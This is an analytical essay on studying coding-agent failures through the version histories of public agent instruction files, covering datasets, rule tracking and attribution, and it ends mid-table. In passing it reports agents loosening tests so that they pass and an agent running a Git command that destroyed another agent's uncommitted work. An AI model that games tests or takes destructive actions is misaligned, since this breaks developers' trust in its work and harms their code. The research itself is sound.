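# Mining public agent instruction files to learn how deployed agents fail

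## What agent instruction files are and how a failure becomes a rule

Agent instruction files are text files in which software developers write standing instructions for coding agents, such as how to build the project, how to run its tests, and which files to leave alone. A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by reading and editing files and running commands. When an agent makes a mistake, the developer often adds a line to the file to prevent it from happening again. Many of these files are in public projects that keep every past version, so anyone can search those versions for lines added after a mistake. Enough of these lines would form a record of how agents fail in ordinary work, rather than on tasks set by researchers.

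How good that record can be depends on what has to happen between the mistake and the line.

### The files and the agents that read them

Programmers keep a project in a repository, a folder whose history is stored by a version-control program, nearly always Git. To save a change, they make a commit, which records the date, the author and a short message. The commit's diff lists the lines removed and added. Someone tracing failures can use commits to find out when an instruction was added, who added it and sometimes why.

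*My AI Adoption Journey* (Hashimoto, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that can chat and "invoke external behavior in a loop". A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and edits again. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that each session starts with a fresh context window, which is the text the model has available while it works. If a developer corrects the agent in one session, the correction is lost in the next unless something carries it over, usually an instruction file.

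The file names differ by tool. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, GitHub's assistant Copilot uses copilot-instructions.md, and the code editor Cursor uses a folder of rule files, .cursor/rules, which replaced a single file called .cursorrules. AGENTS.md is an attempt at a common format. According to its website, it came out of work by OpenAI, Google, Cursor and others, and the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now looks after it. An AGENTS.md file is plain Markdown with no required fields. A large project can put one in every subfolder, and OpenAI's main repository at one point held 88.

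A skill is a folder rather than a single file. It contains a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts, and an agent loads it only when a task calls for it. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its agent Codex, recommends skills for recurring jobs such as drafting release notes. A team can store skills in the repository, which keeps their history as it does for any other file.

Here, a rule is one statement in an agent instruction file that tells the agent to do or not to do something. To count rules, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, defined a rule as the smallest block of text that gives a standalone, actionable constraint. That is usually one bullet point, though a condition and the numbered steps under it count as one rule. They found 7,310 rules in 325 files. A rule that forbids something is a prohibition, such as "Never commit directly to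 the main branch", which Mohsenimofidi, Galster and colleagues (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software*, took from a real project.

Developers write these files with a lot of help from AI. Claude Code's /init command inspects a codebase and drafts a CLAUDE.md, and 71 of the 99 developers whom Cai and colleagues surveyed let an AI generate rules and then refine them. Many rules therefore didn't come from a failure. An agent can also write corrective rules. According to Cursor's documentation page *Rules*, users can tag Cursor in a GitHub discussion and have it update a rule.

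### When a rule reaches the agent, and what it can do there

An agent may never receive a rule that is in its repository. At launch, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the developer starts it and in the folders above. It loads one in a subfolder only when it reads or edits something there. By default, it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it, and versions before 2.1.277 did not read AGENTS.md directly. A Cursor rule can be set to apply always, when the agent judges from a description that the rule is relevant, when a matching file is in use, or when the developer names the rule in the chat. So if an agent breaks a project's rule, it may have ignored the rule or never received it, and the file's history can't show which.

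According to the same documentation, Claude Code strips HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before the text reaches the model, and Anthropic suggests using them for notes to human maintainers. A maintainer can therefore record why a rule exists without using any of the agent's context, and anyone who reads the repository can find the explanation.

Even when a rule loads, the model may not follow it. Anthropic calls the files "context, not enforced configuration". Claude Code gives the model the text as a user message, and the model weighs it along with the task, the code and tool output. Sharma (2026) writes in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files* that "nothing in the agent checks that the rules were kept." Notre Dame's Cooperative Computing Lab warns colleagues in *Cursor Rules in Research Computing* that the model "can still drift". A developer who needs a guarantee has to use something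 else, such as a hook, which is a script that the tool runs at a fixed point regardless of what the model does. Instruction files, skills, hooks, checks and tools together make up the harness, which is everything around the model that shapes its work.

### How many there are

Sharma, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, used GitHub's code search to count AGENTS.md files, leaving out copied and archived repositories, and found 1.4 million on November 27, 2026. That is roughly 70 times the figure of about 20,000 for August 2025. The earlier figure comes from archived copies of the AGENTS.md website, which showed "over 20k" unchanged from August until early December 2025, so the true multiple could be somewhat lower. About half of the 1.4 million files are in subfolders, and 719,000 repositories have one at the top level. CLAUDE.md has fewer files, at 1.1 million, but appears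 in slightly more repositories.

Of GitHub's 100 most-starred repositories, 52 have some kind of instruction file, so these files are not limited to hobby projects. But a file that an agent drafted and nobody has edited since is still counted, even though it contains no record of past failures.

### The official advice on when to add a rule

The histories are promising because the toolmakers tell people to use the files this way. Anthropic's documentation lists four occasions for adding to CLAUDE.md, and the first is that "Claude makes the same mistake a second time". The others are a code review that catches something Claude should have known, a correction that the developer already typed in the previous session, and context that a new teammate would need. The last involves no failure. *CLAUDE.md*, a lesson in Anthropic's training course, reduces the advice to one rule, which is to add the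 correction to the file after the second mistake.

OpenAI gives Codex users the same threshold and adds that they should ask the agent for a retrospective first. Cursor advises adding rules only when the agent makes the same mistake "repeatedly". Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, doesn't wait for a repeat and tries to act every time an agent does something bad. He writes of Ghostty's AGENTS.md that "Each line in that file is based on a bad agent behavior", and that the file almost completely resolved those behaviors. His claim that the file worked is an impression, unsupported by measurement. His account of where the lines came from is more useful here, because he would know why each was added and because it describes the ideal case of a public file made up entirely of corrections.

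It is unclear how typical Ghostty is, though about half of the developers surveyed by Cai and colleagues said they add rules incrementally, when the AI makes mistakes.

### From a failure to a public rule

A corrective edit is a change someone makes to an instruction file because an agent failed. An outsider can find one only if someone notices the failure, thinks it is worth a rule, and writes the rule in a file that the team shares and that is public.

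Failures are easiest to notice when they stop the work. In the OpenAI forum thread *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a user describes Codex running commands for NuGet, a package manager, without the elevated permission they needed, so the commands visibly failed. After seeing this a few times, the user added a line to AGENTS.md telling the agent to "always ask for elevated permission", and reports that the mistake never came back. An agent that loosens a test so that it passes produces no error message. Somebody has to read the diff to catch it, and fewer people do. Sharma points out that developers now give agents tasks that last hours, with no one watching each step, and has run more than 200 agents at once.

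The next filter is a judgement about which failures merit a rule. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes a procedure in which a reviewer's comment becomes a rule only if it points to a general class of mistake and not "a one-off typo". In one example, an agent set up a new internal web client but left it off a security allowlist, and a human reviewer commented on the omission. On February 28, 2026, the team added a rule to put such clients on the list, with a note tracing it to that comment, which makes the rule an excellent example of record-keeping. According to the paper, loading the updated file in later sessions prevents the mistake from recurring, but an advisory file can't guarantee that.

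Developers also have reasons to leave a rule out. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md, because longer files reduce adherence. GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* reports that the maintainers of AutoGPT, an open-source agent project, at first scattered AGENTS.md files everywhere and found that they drew the agent's attention to files that didn't matter. Developers may also block a failure with code, which is stronger than a written rule. The public skill *git safety guard* on skills.cat reports that on December 17, 2025 an agent ran a Git command that wiped out hours of another agent's uncommitted work, which the developers barely recovered. They then added a hook that blocks such commands and happened to describe the incident next to it. If they had committed only the script, a search through instruction files would have missed this failure.

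A developer's correction may never reach a public file. Claude Code supports a personal file, CLAUDE.local.md, which Anthropic tells developers to keep out of version control. It also has auto memory, on by default in local sessions, in which Claude saves notes for itself, including the user's corrections. Those notes stay on one machine. Developers have less need to write down a correction publicly if the agent has already saved it, which makes failures harder to find by mining public files. Some projects deliberately keep a whole file private. OpenStack's *Agentic Coding*, a guide for contributors to the cloud software Nova, has Git ignore CLAUDE.md so that people can keep a personal one out of the project's review history.

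What survives all this can be terse. Here is a real commit message that Mohsenimofidi and colleagues found in the history of the AGENTS.md of rsyslog, a logging program:

> AI support: Agent shall no longer call stylecheck.sh

The diff deleted an instruction that evidently told agents to run a style-checking script. The script may have made agents "fix" code that was fine, it may have been slow, or the project may have dropped it. The message fits all three explanations, but only the first would make this a corrective edit. The edit also shows that a correction can be a deletion, which a search for new prohibitions alone would miss.

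### Why rule counts and failure counts differ

The steps multiply. For one kind of failure,

$$\text{expected rules} = N \times f \times d \times w$$

where $N$ is the number of tasks that agents carry out, $f$ is the share of tasks in which the failure occurs, $d$ is the chance that someone notices it, and $w$ is the chance that a noticed failure ends up as a rule in a public file. The last factor bundles together the judgement that a rule is worthwhile, the choice of a shared file and the openness of the repository.

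An invented example shows what this does to a count. Suppose failure A is rare and loud, and failure B is common and quiet.

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks with the failure ($f$) | 1% | 3% |
| Chance that someone notices ($d$) | 90% | 10% |
| Chance that a noticed failure leads to a rule ($w$) | 50% | 50% |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 1 | 3 |
| Expected rules per 100 tasks | 0.45 | 0.15 |

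Failure B is three times as common as failure A but yields a third as many rules. An estimate of their relative frequency based on rule counts would be off by a factor of nine, which is the ratio of their chances of being noticed.

The official documentation makes this worse by advising developers to wait until they have noticed the same failure twice. If tasks are independent, the same invented numbers give about a 23% chance of noticing A at least twice in 100 tasks, and about a 4% chance for B. The ratio in favour of the loud failure therefore rises from 3:1 to about 6:1. For failures that people seldom notice, waiting for the second time comes close to squaring the original ratio.

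Running more tasks, by contrast, reduces the distortion. A project rarely writes the same rule twice, so the formula overstates the count once a rule exists, and it makes more sense to count projects that have the rule. If developers may again act on any failure they notice, the chance that a project has the rule after $N$ tasks is $1-(1-fdw)^N$. After 1,000 tasks, 99% of projects would have a rule against A and 78% would have one against B. The ranking is still wrong, but the gap is smaller because nearly every busy project has by then encountered and noticed both failures.

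None of these quantities is visible in a repository. Git does not store how many tasks agents attempted, and a failure that nobody noticed leaves no commit. A rule can show that a kind of failure probably happened at least once. Converting rule counts into failure rates would require estimates of $N$, $d$ and $w$ from other sources. Estimating $d$ is the hard part because it requires knowing about failures that people missed.

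### What the method asks for

To use the files as evidence, a researcher would have to collect them with their full histories, separate the corrective edits from the rest, sort the failures behind those edits, and check whether each failure was real and whether current agents still commit it. Each existing study does only part of this.

Researchers have most often studied what the files contain and how they are maintained. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 2,303 files from 1,925 repositories and found that they grow through frequent, small additions. This pattern would fit people adding rules after mistakes, but it would also fit projects that keep gaining features. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared files for different tools in the same repository. They checked 386 pairs of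 sections by hand and found divergent guidance in 16.1% of them. Developers can therefore add a correction to one agent's file without adding it to another's.

There is less research on the reasons for edits. Mohsenimofidi and colleagues sorted 169 commits by what had changed and left intent for later work. Cai and colleagues looked for the reasons behind 1,540 rule changes and found enough context to assign one to 511 of them. *How Do Developers Maintain and Evolve Their Agents' Instructions?* (2026) is a plan for a study that would treat corrective changes, including those that follow agent failures, as a separate category. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) examines rule removal and models the chance that a rule disappears as it ages. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study, goes furthest beyond the files themselves and uses newer versions of the model to rerun tasks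 that an agent once failed. Its author knew of no earlier work that had checked whether accumulated lessons are still needed after a model update.

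## Collecting the files and rebuilding their histories

A search for corrective edits starts from a list of repositories. The list affects which failures the search can find, because projects differ in how much work they give agents, how closely people read the results and how often anyone revises the instruction file.

### Which repositories to search

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues started from AIDev, a curated list of repositories to which coding agents have contributed. They kept the 8,370 with at least five stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks, and looked in the top folder of each for three file names. Agents have worked in all of these projects, so they have had the chance to fail there. But the list favours agents that leave public traces, because AIDev is a collection of pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before a maintainer accepts them. In *Promises,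 Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code was the most widely adopted agent, but they report that its workflow did not include pull requests until September 29, 2025.

Cai and colleagues instead chose projects whose developers say they built them with an AI editor. Agents probably write more of the code in these projects and so produce more failures per month of work. The developers may also be more willing than most to accept code without reading it, which would leave quiet failures unrecorded.

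Another way to collect files is to search GitHub for a file name and keep every result. Sun, Akhoundali and colleagues (2026) collected 12,110 .cursorrules files this way for *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects*. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per query, so they split the search by adding keywords. Most of the files came from tiny projects. The median repository had 29 commits, and 68.5% of repositories had only one maintainer.

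In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) selected repositories without considering whether they used agents. The census covered every public GitHub repository that on October 16, 2026 had at least 1,000 stars, a push in the previous 90 days and one of thirteen main programming languages, excluding forks and archived projects. Of these 22,854 repositories, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in the top-level folder. The share was 23.2% among repositories with 1,000 to 5,000 stars and 59.6% among the 89 with more than 100,000. It also varied by language, from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript.

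The census includes projects without instruction files, so they can be compared with projects that have them. Projects about language models or agents make up 27.9% of adopters and 13.3% of comparable non-adopters. A tally of failures from public files will therefore contain many mistakes made while building AI tools, even if the sample of repositories is perfect.

*GHAgentFiles*, by Cardoen, Mens and Decan, also selected repositories regardless of whether they used agents, but did so by activity. It covers 165,281 repositories that were at least a year old on July 1, 2026, and had at least 300 commits, including one or more in the last year. About 17% had contained an instruction, skill or subagent file at some point. (A subagent file describes a specialised agent that another agent delegates work to.) The age requirement excludes every project begun after mid-2025, including many that agents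 have worked on from the start.

| Study | Repositories searched | Repositories with files | Changed after creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues | 8,370 with agent contributions | 1,925 | 59–67% of files, depending on the tool |
| Sun and colleagues | Any with a .cursorrules file | 11,427 | 32.7% of files |
| Zarzycki | 22,854 popular and active | 6,006 | 81.8% of instruction sets |
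| Cardoen and colleagues | 165,281 established and active | 27,717 | Not reported |

The last column matters most for finding corrective edits. The census counted instruction sets, each of which is the combined text of a repository's top-level AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. The .cursorrules search found about twice as many files as the census found instruction sets, but only about 3,960 of those files have a later edit, compared with 4,860 instruction sets. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the .cursorrules collection ended in September 2025, a year before the census.

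Popular projects tend to have reviewers, who notice failures that a lone developer would miss, so these projects' rules will lean towards whatever reviewers object to. None of these samples covers private company code. Robbes and colleagues point out that open-source contributors often pay for their own agent subscriptions while companies pay for their staff's, so agents may do quite different work in the two settings.

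GHAgentFiles is the best of the four starting points for finding as many corrective edits as possible, because it is the largest and keeps deleted files. The census is better for estimating how common something is among popular projects, because its denominator is clear.

### From a file to its history

The researcher first has to decide which paths to search. Cardoen and colleagues read the documentation of six agents, agreed on a list of path patterns and wrote a tool, cofee, that extracts every matching file. The patterns cover AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md in any folder, Cursor's old and new rule locations, Copilot's instruction files and several others.

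Matching by name alone brings in some wrong files. A few matches dated from before language models were in use, so the team dropped 136 histories, covering instruction files created before November 2022 and skills created before October 2025. They then read 666 random files to judge whether each was meant for an agent. All three authors said "yes" for 76.4% and "maybe" for 15.9%; for the rest, some said "yes" and others "maybe". The "maybe" files could also have been guides for human contributors, so a mistake recorded in one might be a person's.

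Sharma found half of AGENTS.md files in subfolders, so a search of only the top folder, like the census, would miss them. GHAgentFiles has 58,372 current instruction files in 24,836 repositories, an average of more than two per repository. A correction about one component may well be in that component's own folder, so a top-level search probably over-represents general rules.

The next step is to list the commits that touched each file. Developers usually write a change on a branch, a separate line of commits, and then merge it into the main line. The merge commit has two parents, the previous commit on the main line and the last one on the branch. The cofee tool walks backwards from the newest commit and follows only the first parent of each merge, which is normally the one on the main line.

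This first-parent rule produces a single sequence of versions, but it skips the commits made on merged branches. Suppose a developer adds an instruction on a branch with the message "Agent deleted the migrations again", then merges the branch. The first-parent history contains at most the merge commit, whose message may be only "Merge pull request 412". A researcher can still recover the developer's explanation by following the merge's second parent.

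Renames can also cut a history short. GHAgentFiles gives each file an identifier that stays the same when the file is renamed. Zarzycki used GitHub's history for each path, which starts again after a rename. To measure the resulting error, Zarzycki checked a random sample of 800 repositories that seemed to have started with AGENTS.md and found that 3.8% had actually started with CLAUDE.md.

A larger problem arises when text moves to a new file but the old file remains. In 337 of the census repositories, developers replaced the contents of CLAUDE.md with a pointer to AGENTS.md, usually in the same commit that created AGENTS.md. Git records no rename because CLAUDE.md still exists, so an identifier that follows renames doesn't help. A rule written in 2025 and moved in 2026 then appears to date from the day it was moved.

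Instruction text can move between files, as it did in the Linux service manager systemd. Version 259 has a *copilot-instructions.md* with rules against compiling single files and inventing build commands, and nearly the same rules appear in the AGENTS.md of version 260.1. Someone who looked only at the history of AGENTS.md would date the rules too late and might search the wrong month for the failure that prompted them. It is therefore worth searching every instruction file the repository has ever had before dating a rule.

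Links between the files cause double counting. Of the 2,388 census repositories with both filenames, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that points to AGENTS.md, 182 have the reverse, and only 598 have separate content in each file. Some of the pointers are symbolic links, which are aliases for another file. Git doesn't record a change to the link when its target changes, so a CLAUDE.md that is only a link looks as if nobody has revised it. This may partly explain why 80.0% of AGENTS.md files but only 67.7% of CLAUDE.md files have more than one commit. Zarzycki avoids double counting by resolving the links and treating the two files as one instruction set.

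The last gap is deleted files, because Zarzycki traced the history only of files that existed on the census date. The cofee tool examines every commit on the main line, so it also finds files that developers later removed. GHAgentFiles has 72,100 histories of instruction files, and 19% of those files no longer existed in July 2026. A study that starts from current files would miss those histories and underrepresent projects that gave up on an agent, since they are more likely to have deleted its file.

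### What GHAgentFiles contains and what it lacks

The whole dataset has 142,294 file histories with 401,873 revisions, dated from November 22, 2022 to July 1, 2026. Instruction files account for 239,240 of the revisions. Leaving out the first revision of each instruction file, there are about 167,000 later changes, including renames and deletions, in which to look for corrective edits.

For each revision, the dataset lists the repository, the agent the file belongs to, the type of file, the persistent identifier and the commit hash. It also includes the names and email addresses of the author and the committer, the current and previous paths, the type of change, flags for symbolic links, and two dates. The first date is when someone wrote the change, which is closer to the failure than the second, when the change entered the branch. A separate archive has the full text of every version, so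 anyone can compute what changed.

The list of fields omits the commit message, where a developer is most likely to mention what an agent did wrong. It also omits the other files changed in the same commit, which might show how the damage was repaired. A researcher has to use the commit hashes to fetch both from the original repositories, for 150,521 commits that touch instruction files. Some of those repositories will have disappeared or had their histories rewritten by then.

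Even a complete history records only part of agents' work. Robbes and colleagues report that more than 40% of projects with some sign of a coding agent have none in their commits. About 20% of projects with agent guidance or configuration files keep all of them out of version control by listing them in .gitignore, which tells Git what files to skip. That list is usually public, so a researcher can at least count the projects that exclude their files.

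The prompt is also usually missing, so a history may contain the rule that followed a failure but not the request that led to it. The model is often unknown too, because tools such as Copilot let users choose among several and don't record the choice. The date of a rule narrows down the possible models but doesn't identify the one that failed.

### From versions to single rules

A commit is too coarse a unit for counting failures. When Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues labelled 100 random commits to existing files, 33 of them made more than one kind of change, such as adding one instruction and rewording another. Lines don't work either, since one line can contain two rules.

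Zarzycki used a language model, Claude Haiku 5.5, to split each file into statements. A statement is a single claim or instruction, regardless of line breaks. For each one, the model returned a quotation from the file, a restatement that makes sense on its own, and the subject. This produced 341,852 statements, and 99.4% of the quotations matched the source exactly. On average, a little over half of a repository's statements were rules, and the rest were descriptions and references.

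The extracted words are genuine, but the text may still be split into statements in the wrong places. Zarzycki checked 60 statements by hand and accepted the boundaries of 55. The other five were each missing a part. Deciding which statements are rules was harder. Even with references left out, Zarzycki's labels of "rule" or "description" matched the models' in only 82–83% of cases. A line such as a test command with a comment can both describe the project and instruct the agent. These figures are rough because they come from one reviewer and 60 statements.

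The census lists rules but not their histories, because Zarzycki segmented each file only as it stood on one day. To build the histories, a researcher has to match each rule in one version of a file to the rule that continues it in the next, or conclude that it was removed.

Exact matching is a poor way to track rules across commits, because developers often reword them. In the sample of 100 commits, 32 modified existing instructions and 19 deleted some. If each of those commits touched one rule, exact matching would report 51 deletions instead of 19 and count the 32 modified rules as new. An analyst could then mistake each of the 32 for a response to a new failure.

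A common alternative is to compare the sets of words in two rules, $A$ and $B$, with the Jaccard similarity:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the two rules use the same words and 0 when they share none. Zarzycki used an estimate of it, with a threshold of 0.8, to find near-identical files. For example, the newer version of the systemd rule against running compilation and tests as separate steps no longer writes "never" and "always" in capitals, and it adds two hyphens to a command. Ignoring capitals, the old version has 28 different words or symbols and the new one has the same 28 plus the hyphens, so the similarity is 28/29, or 0.97, and the two versions are correctly matched.

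Now suppose a developer had instead reversed the rule by changing its first word from "never" to "always". Because "always" already occurs later in the rule, the set would lose only one word, and the similarity would be 27/28, or 0.96, which is almost the same as for the harmless edit. Similarity is useful for finding rules that may belong together, but a person or a model then has to read each changed pair and decide whether both versions mean the same thing.

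A model may also segment the same paragraph differently in two revisions, creating the appearance of a change that never happened. It is safer to compare the raw texts first, keep the existing segments for unchanged passages, and segment only what is new. This also saves money. Zarzycki paid $195.68 to extract and annotate the statements of 6,578 files. At that rate, processing every revision of an instruction file in GHAgentFiles from scratch would cost about $7,100, which is affordable, but most of it would be spent on text that hasn't changed. Comparing revisions this way fails when someone rewrites a whole file at once, because few of the old rules can then be matched to new ones.

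### Text that came from somewhere else

Rules that don't record a local failure can come from a generator such as Claude Code's /init command, from a software framework or from other people's files. Zarzycki searched the census for traces of each source.

| Trace | Share of instruction sets | How Zarzycki recognised it |
|---|---|---|
| Generator signature | 15.8% | Opening line of Claude Code's /init, or the headings of Codex's |
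| Tool-inserted block | 1.6% | The markers that the tool puts around its text |
| Paragraph shared across owners | 3.4% | At least 80 characters, identical in the files of three or more owners |
| Near-copy of another owner's whole file | 1.0% | Similarity of at least 0.8 |
| Any of these | 19.4% | |

These are shares of instruction sets, so they don't show how much of the text is second-hand. A set counts as generated if it still has the standard opening line, even if people have since rewritten everything below it. The figure for generators is also incomplete. Claude Code leaves a fixed sentence, but Codex leaves only a typical set of headings, and other tools leave nothing recognisable.

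Developers went on to edit 82.4% of the sets with a generator signature, about the same as the 81.7% for the others. Discarding whole files because of a signature would lose those edits, so it is better to set aside only the generated text in the first version.

The first version of an instruction file can also record failures. A commit message from Fedora, the Linux distribution, introduces a new AGENTS.md by listing mistakes AI tools make without one, including wrong file extensions, relative paths where the project requires fixed ones, and attempts to "fix" intentional patterns. The wording suggests that maintainers had seen these mistakes in real contributions. If so, the first commit contains several corrections that would be lost by a filter that drops every creation commit.

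Tool-inserted blocks are harder to judge because they can look just like lessons. The web framework Next.js writes a block into 44 of the census's instruction sets, warning the model that the framework may differ from what it learned in training. The warning addresses a real weakness of language models, but its presence in 44 projects is not evidence of 44 incidents. Without the markers around it, such a block can be identified only by its wording.

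Copying can inflate a count in the same way. vLLM's *editing agent instructions*, a guide from a project for running language models, warns against adding a rule for every incident without pruning. verl-omni's *Editing Agent Instructions* gives the same warning in the same words. If these were rules in an AGENTS.md, a simple tally would count them as the separate experience of two projects. The census test would also miss this pair unless a third owner had the same text.

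A copied rule still has some value as evidence, because a developer may have copied it after running into the same problem. It is better to count the original once and record the copies separately as adoptions, using the histories to identify who had the text first. In the census, for example, one set of general behavioural guidelines for agents appears in 32 instruction sets. Counting each appearance as an independent report would make the guidelines look like a strong consensus about how agents fail.

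The same two guides also tell people to keep pull request references out of AGENTS.md. This keeps the file short for the agent but omits the links that would connect rules to their causes.

### Edits that an agent wrote

AI-marked commits need different treatment and should not be removed as machine-written filler. A commit is AI-marked if its message or author address carries a coding agent's signature, usually in a line at the end that names the agent as co-author. In the census, 24.5% of the 106,279 commits that touched the instruction files are AI-marked, or about 26,000.

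Filtering out AI-written edits would delete some rules that were added to correct an agent's mistakes. In April 2026, developers of DPDK, a set of libraries for fast network processing, were discussing an AGENTS.md for AI code reviewers. One of them passed on advice to avoid "do not" instructions. Hemminger (2026), in *[PATCH v13 1/6] doc*, replied that many of these lines were there to suppress false positives and were "Mostly AI edits after telling it to shut up about something." In those cases, the AI wrote the rule because a person had complained about its false alarms, which makes it a corrective edit.

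The number of AI-marked edits like this is unknown. An agent may equally have updated a list of folders or tidied the headings. The mark is the same in every case, so each edit needs the same test of its cause as a human edit.

The absence of a mark is just as weak a signal. Among census repositories with any AI-marked commit in their latest 100, 88.0% have a Claude marker, but that share depends on which tools add a marker by default as well as which tools people use. Project policy also affects whether commits are marked. Of the files with rules on commit messages, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. These policies can change. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Linux kernel project dropped its requirement to tag AI contributions. A fall in AI-marked commits after such a decision wouldn't mean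 that agents were writing less.

### Rules meant for the person behind the agent

Some rules are written to catch people who use agents. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes two from 2026, citing the Linux news site Phoronix and the projects' own files. One is from NetworkManager, which handles network connections on Linux. The project added a line to AGENTS.md that requires any bot to include the word "biblioklept" (a book thief) in its commit messages and other communication with the project. Automated checks search submissions for the word.

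Churchill reports that systemd added its marker in the test release 262-rc2. An agent that changes source code must put a note at the top of the README asking the contributor to remove it after reviewing the work. If the note is still there when the patch arrives, nobody has read the patch properly. The AGENTS.md in version 260.1 already had a section on disclosing AI contributions, a milder attempt to deal with the same concern.

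Both lines look like ordinary rules, and a classifier would probably label them as commit message or documentation rules. But the failure they respond to is a contributor's failure to review a patch, not the agent's. One way to separate such lines from rules about agent failures is to ask whether following the rule perfectly would improve the agent's work. Running the full build before submitting would improve it, but adding "biblioklept" to a message would not.

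The question doesn't settle every case. A maintainer may have written a rule against AI co-author lines to set a policy about credit, or after repeatedly deleting them. Discussion of the edit can help show which. In October 2025, Bitcoin Core developers debated an AGENTS.md in the pull request *doc* (2025). One objected to disclosure, saying that a language model "is just a tool", and another called a hidden marker clever but agreed that it was a bad idea. They were debating how contributors should behave, so a disclosure rule that came out of the discussion would not belong in a tally of agent failures.

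## Deciding whether a failure prompted an edit

Suppose a developer adds the line "Never edit files in the generated folder" to AGENTS.md. An agent may have edited one of those files and broken the build. But the developer may instead have anticipated the problem, copied the line from another project or accepted it from a tool that writes instruction files, and the diff would look the same. The failure, if there was one, probably happened in a chat session that never left the developer's machine. This is the hardest step in the method because an outsider has to infer the cause from whatever the developer left in the repository.

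An outsider needs evidence that something went wrong, that an agent did it, and that the developer changed the file in response before calling an edit corrective. Most traces provide only some of this evidence.

### What each trace can establish

The wording of a rule is always available, but it is weak evidence that a failure prompted the rule, because people also write prohibitions as policy or as a precaution. Capital letters don't help either. Zarzycki predicted that projects whose files use more emphasis would be more likely to have rules about typical agent failures, but the odds were 7% lower for each standard deviation of extra emphasis.

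According to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a line such as "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but records how the code looked when somebody wrote it. A developer might later rewrite the line because the project has moved to a logging library, even if no agent did anything wrong. Rules that correct an agent's behavior can be worded positively, so a search for "never" and "do not" would miss the Codex user's rule to "always ask for elevated permission".

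Deletions are just as ambiguous, because they may be routine upkeep rather than a response to a failure. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) cites Anthropic's advice to review CLAUDE.md periodically and remove outdated or conflicting instructions.

A commit message can be enough to show that an agent's failure prompted an edit if its author names the agent and describes what it did, but most authors write much less. The word "fix" may refer to a typo in the instruction file, a wrong command or a bug in the product. Agents write some of the messages, and an agent can summarise a diff accurately while leaving out the complaint that led to it.

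The other files in the commit can show the damage. If a developer adds the rule about generated files and restores one of them in the same commit, something probably went wrong with that file. To find out whether an agent caused the damage, a researcher has to trace the bad lines back to the commit that introduced them and check whether that commit is AI-marked. Files can also share a commit by coincidence. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that commits that revise a skill change a median of seven files, compared with two for other commits in the same repositories. Sometimes the other files suggest a reason for the edit other than a failure. In one skill for organising notes, the path to a changelog gained an underscore because the project had renamed the file.

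Shanto and colleagues used timing. They called an edit reactive if it followed a failed or heavily reviewed agent pull request within 14 days. By this measure, 48.2% of edits to Copilot's instruction files were reactive, while 52.5% of edits to AGENTS.md stood alone, with no code change in the same pull request and no recent failure. The authors caution that timing doesn't establish motive. In fact, chance could produce a figure of this size. If failed or heavily reviewed pull requests arrived at random once every three weeks on average, about 49% of all edits would follow one within 14 days, whatever their cause:

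$$1 - e^{-14/21} \approx 0.49$$

A comparison with edits to an unrelated file in the same repositories, such as the README, would show how much of the 48.2% is coincidence. The analysis also misses rules that developers commit directly, because its data come from AIDev's pull requests.

A linked issue or code review is the best evidence that a failure prompted an edit, because somebody usually wrote it before the edit and for a different purpose. For example, the rule about the security allowlist came with a note that tied it to a reviewer's comment. An issue without such a note is less useful, because it may show that something broke without showing whether an agent broke it or whether the rule was a response.

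*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a way to collect developers' explanations in bulk. It studies changes to a related kind of text, the built-in instructions that coding-agent software sends to its model. For four open-source agents, a language model searched the source history for the commits behind each change, and a program checked that each commit the model named fell between the two releases being compared. The researchers then categorized the motives developers gave in the commit messages and associated pull requests. For a project's own instruction file, Git already identifies the commit behind each change, so a researcher can go straight to the pull request.

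### How Cai and colleagues looked for reasons

Cai and colleagues made the most careful attempt so far to work out why developers change individual rules. Of their 83 projects, 55 had rule files that changed after creation. The researchers split the diffs into 1,894 changes to single rules and dropped the 354 that affected only punctuation, spacing or line breaks, leaving 1,540.

They began by asking whether anyone could determine the reason for each change. Two people, the first author and a software practitioner, practised on 30 changes and then judged another 278 independently. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. (Kappa measures agreement between coders beyond what chance would produce, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.)

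Three language models, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, GLM 5 and Qwen3 Max, then judged all 1,540 changes. Their prompt told them to count a reason as clear only if the rule matched the path of a file changed in the same commit or fitted the meaning of the commit message. Agreement among the models was 0.78 on a version of kappa for several coders, and their majority verdict agreed with the two people at 0.78 and 0.75. All three models agreed that 504 changes had a clear reason. The first author reviewed every decision and added seven, bringing the total to 511, about a third of the changes.

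The first author then read the 511 and sorted them into six reasons, discussing borderline cases with a colleague.

| Reason | What it covers | Changes | Share of 511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Extending the AI's work to new parts of the project or new editor features | 150 | 29.35% |
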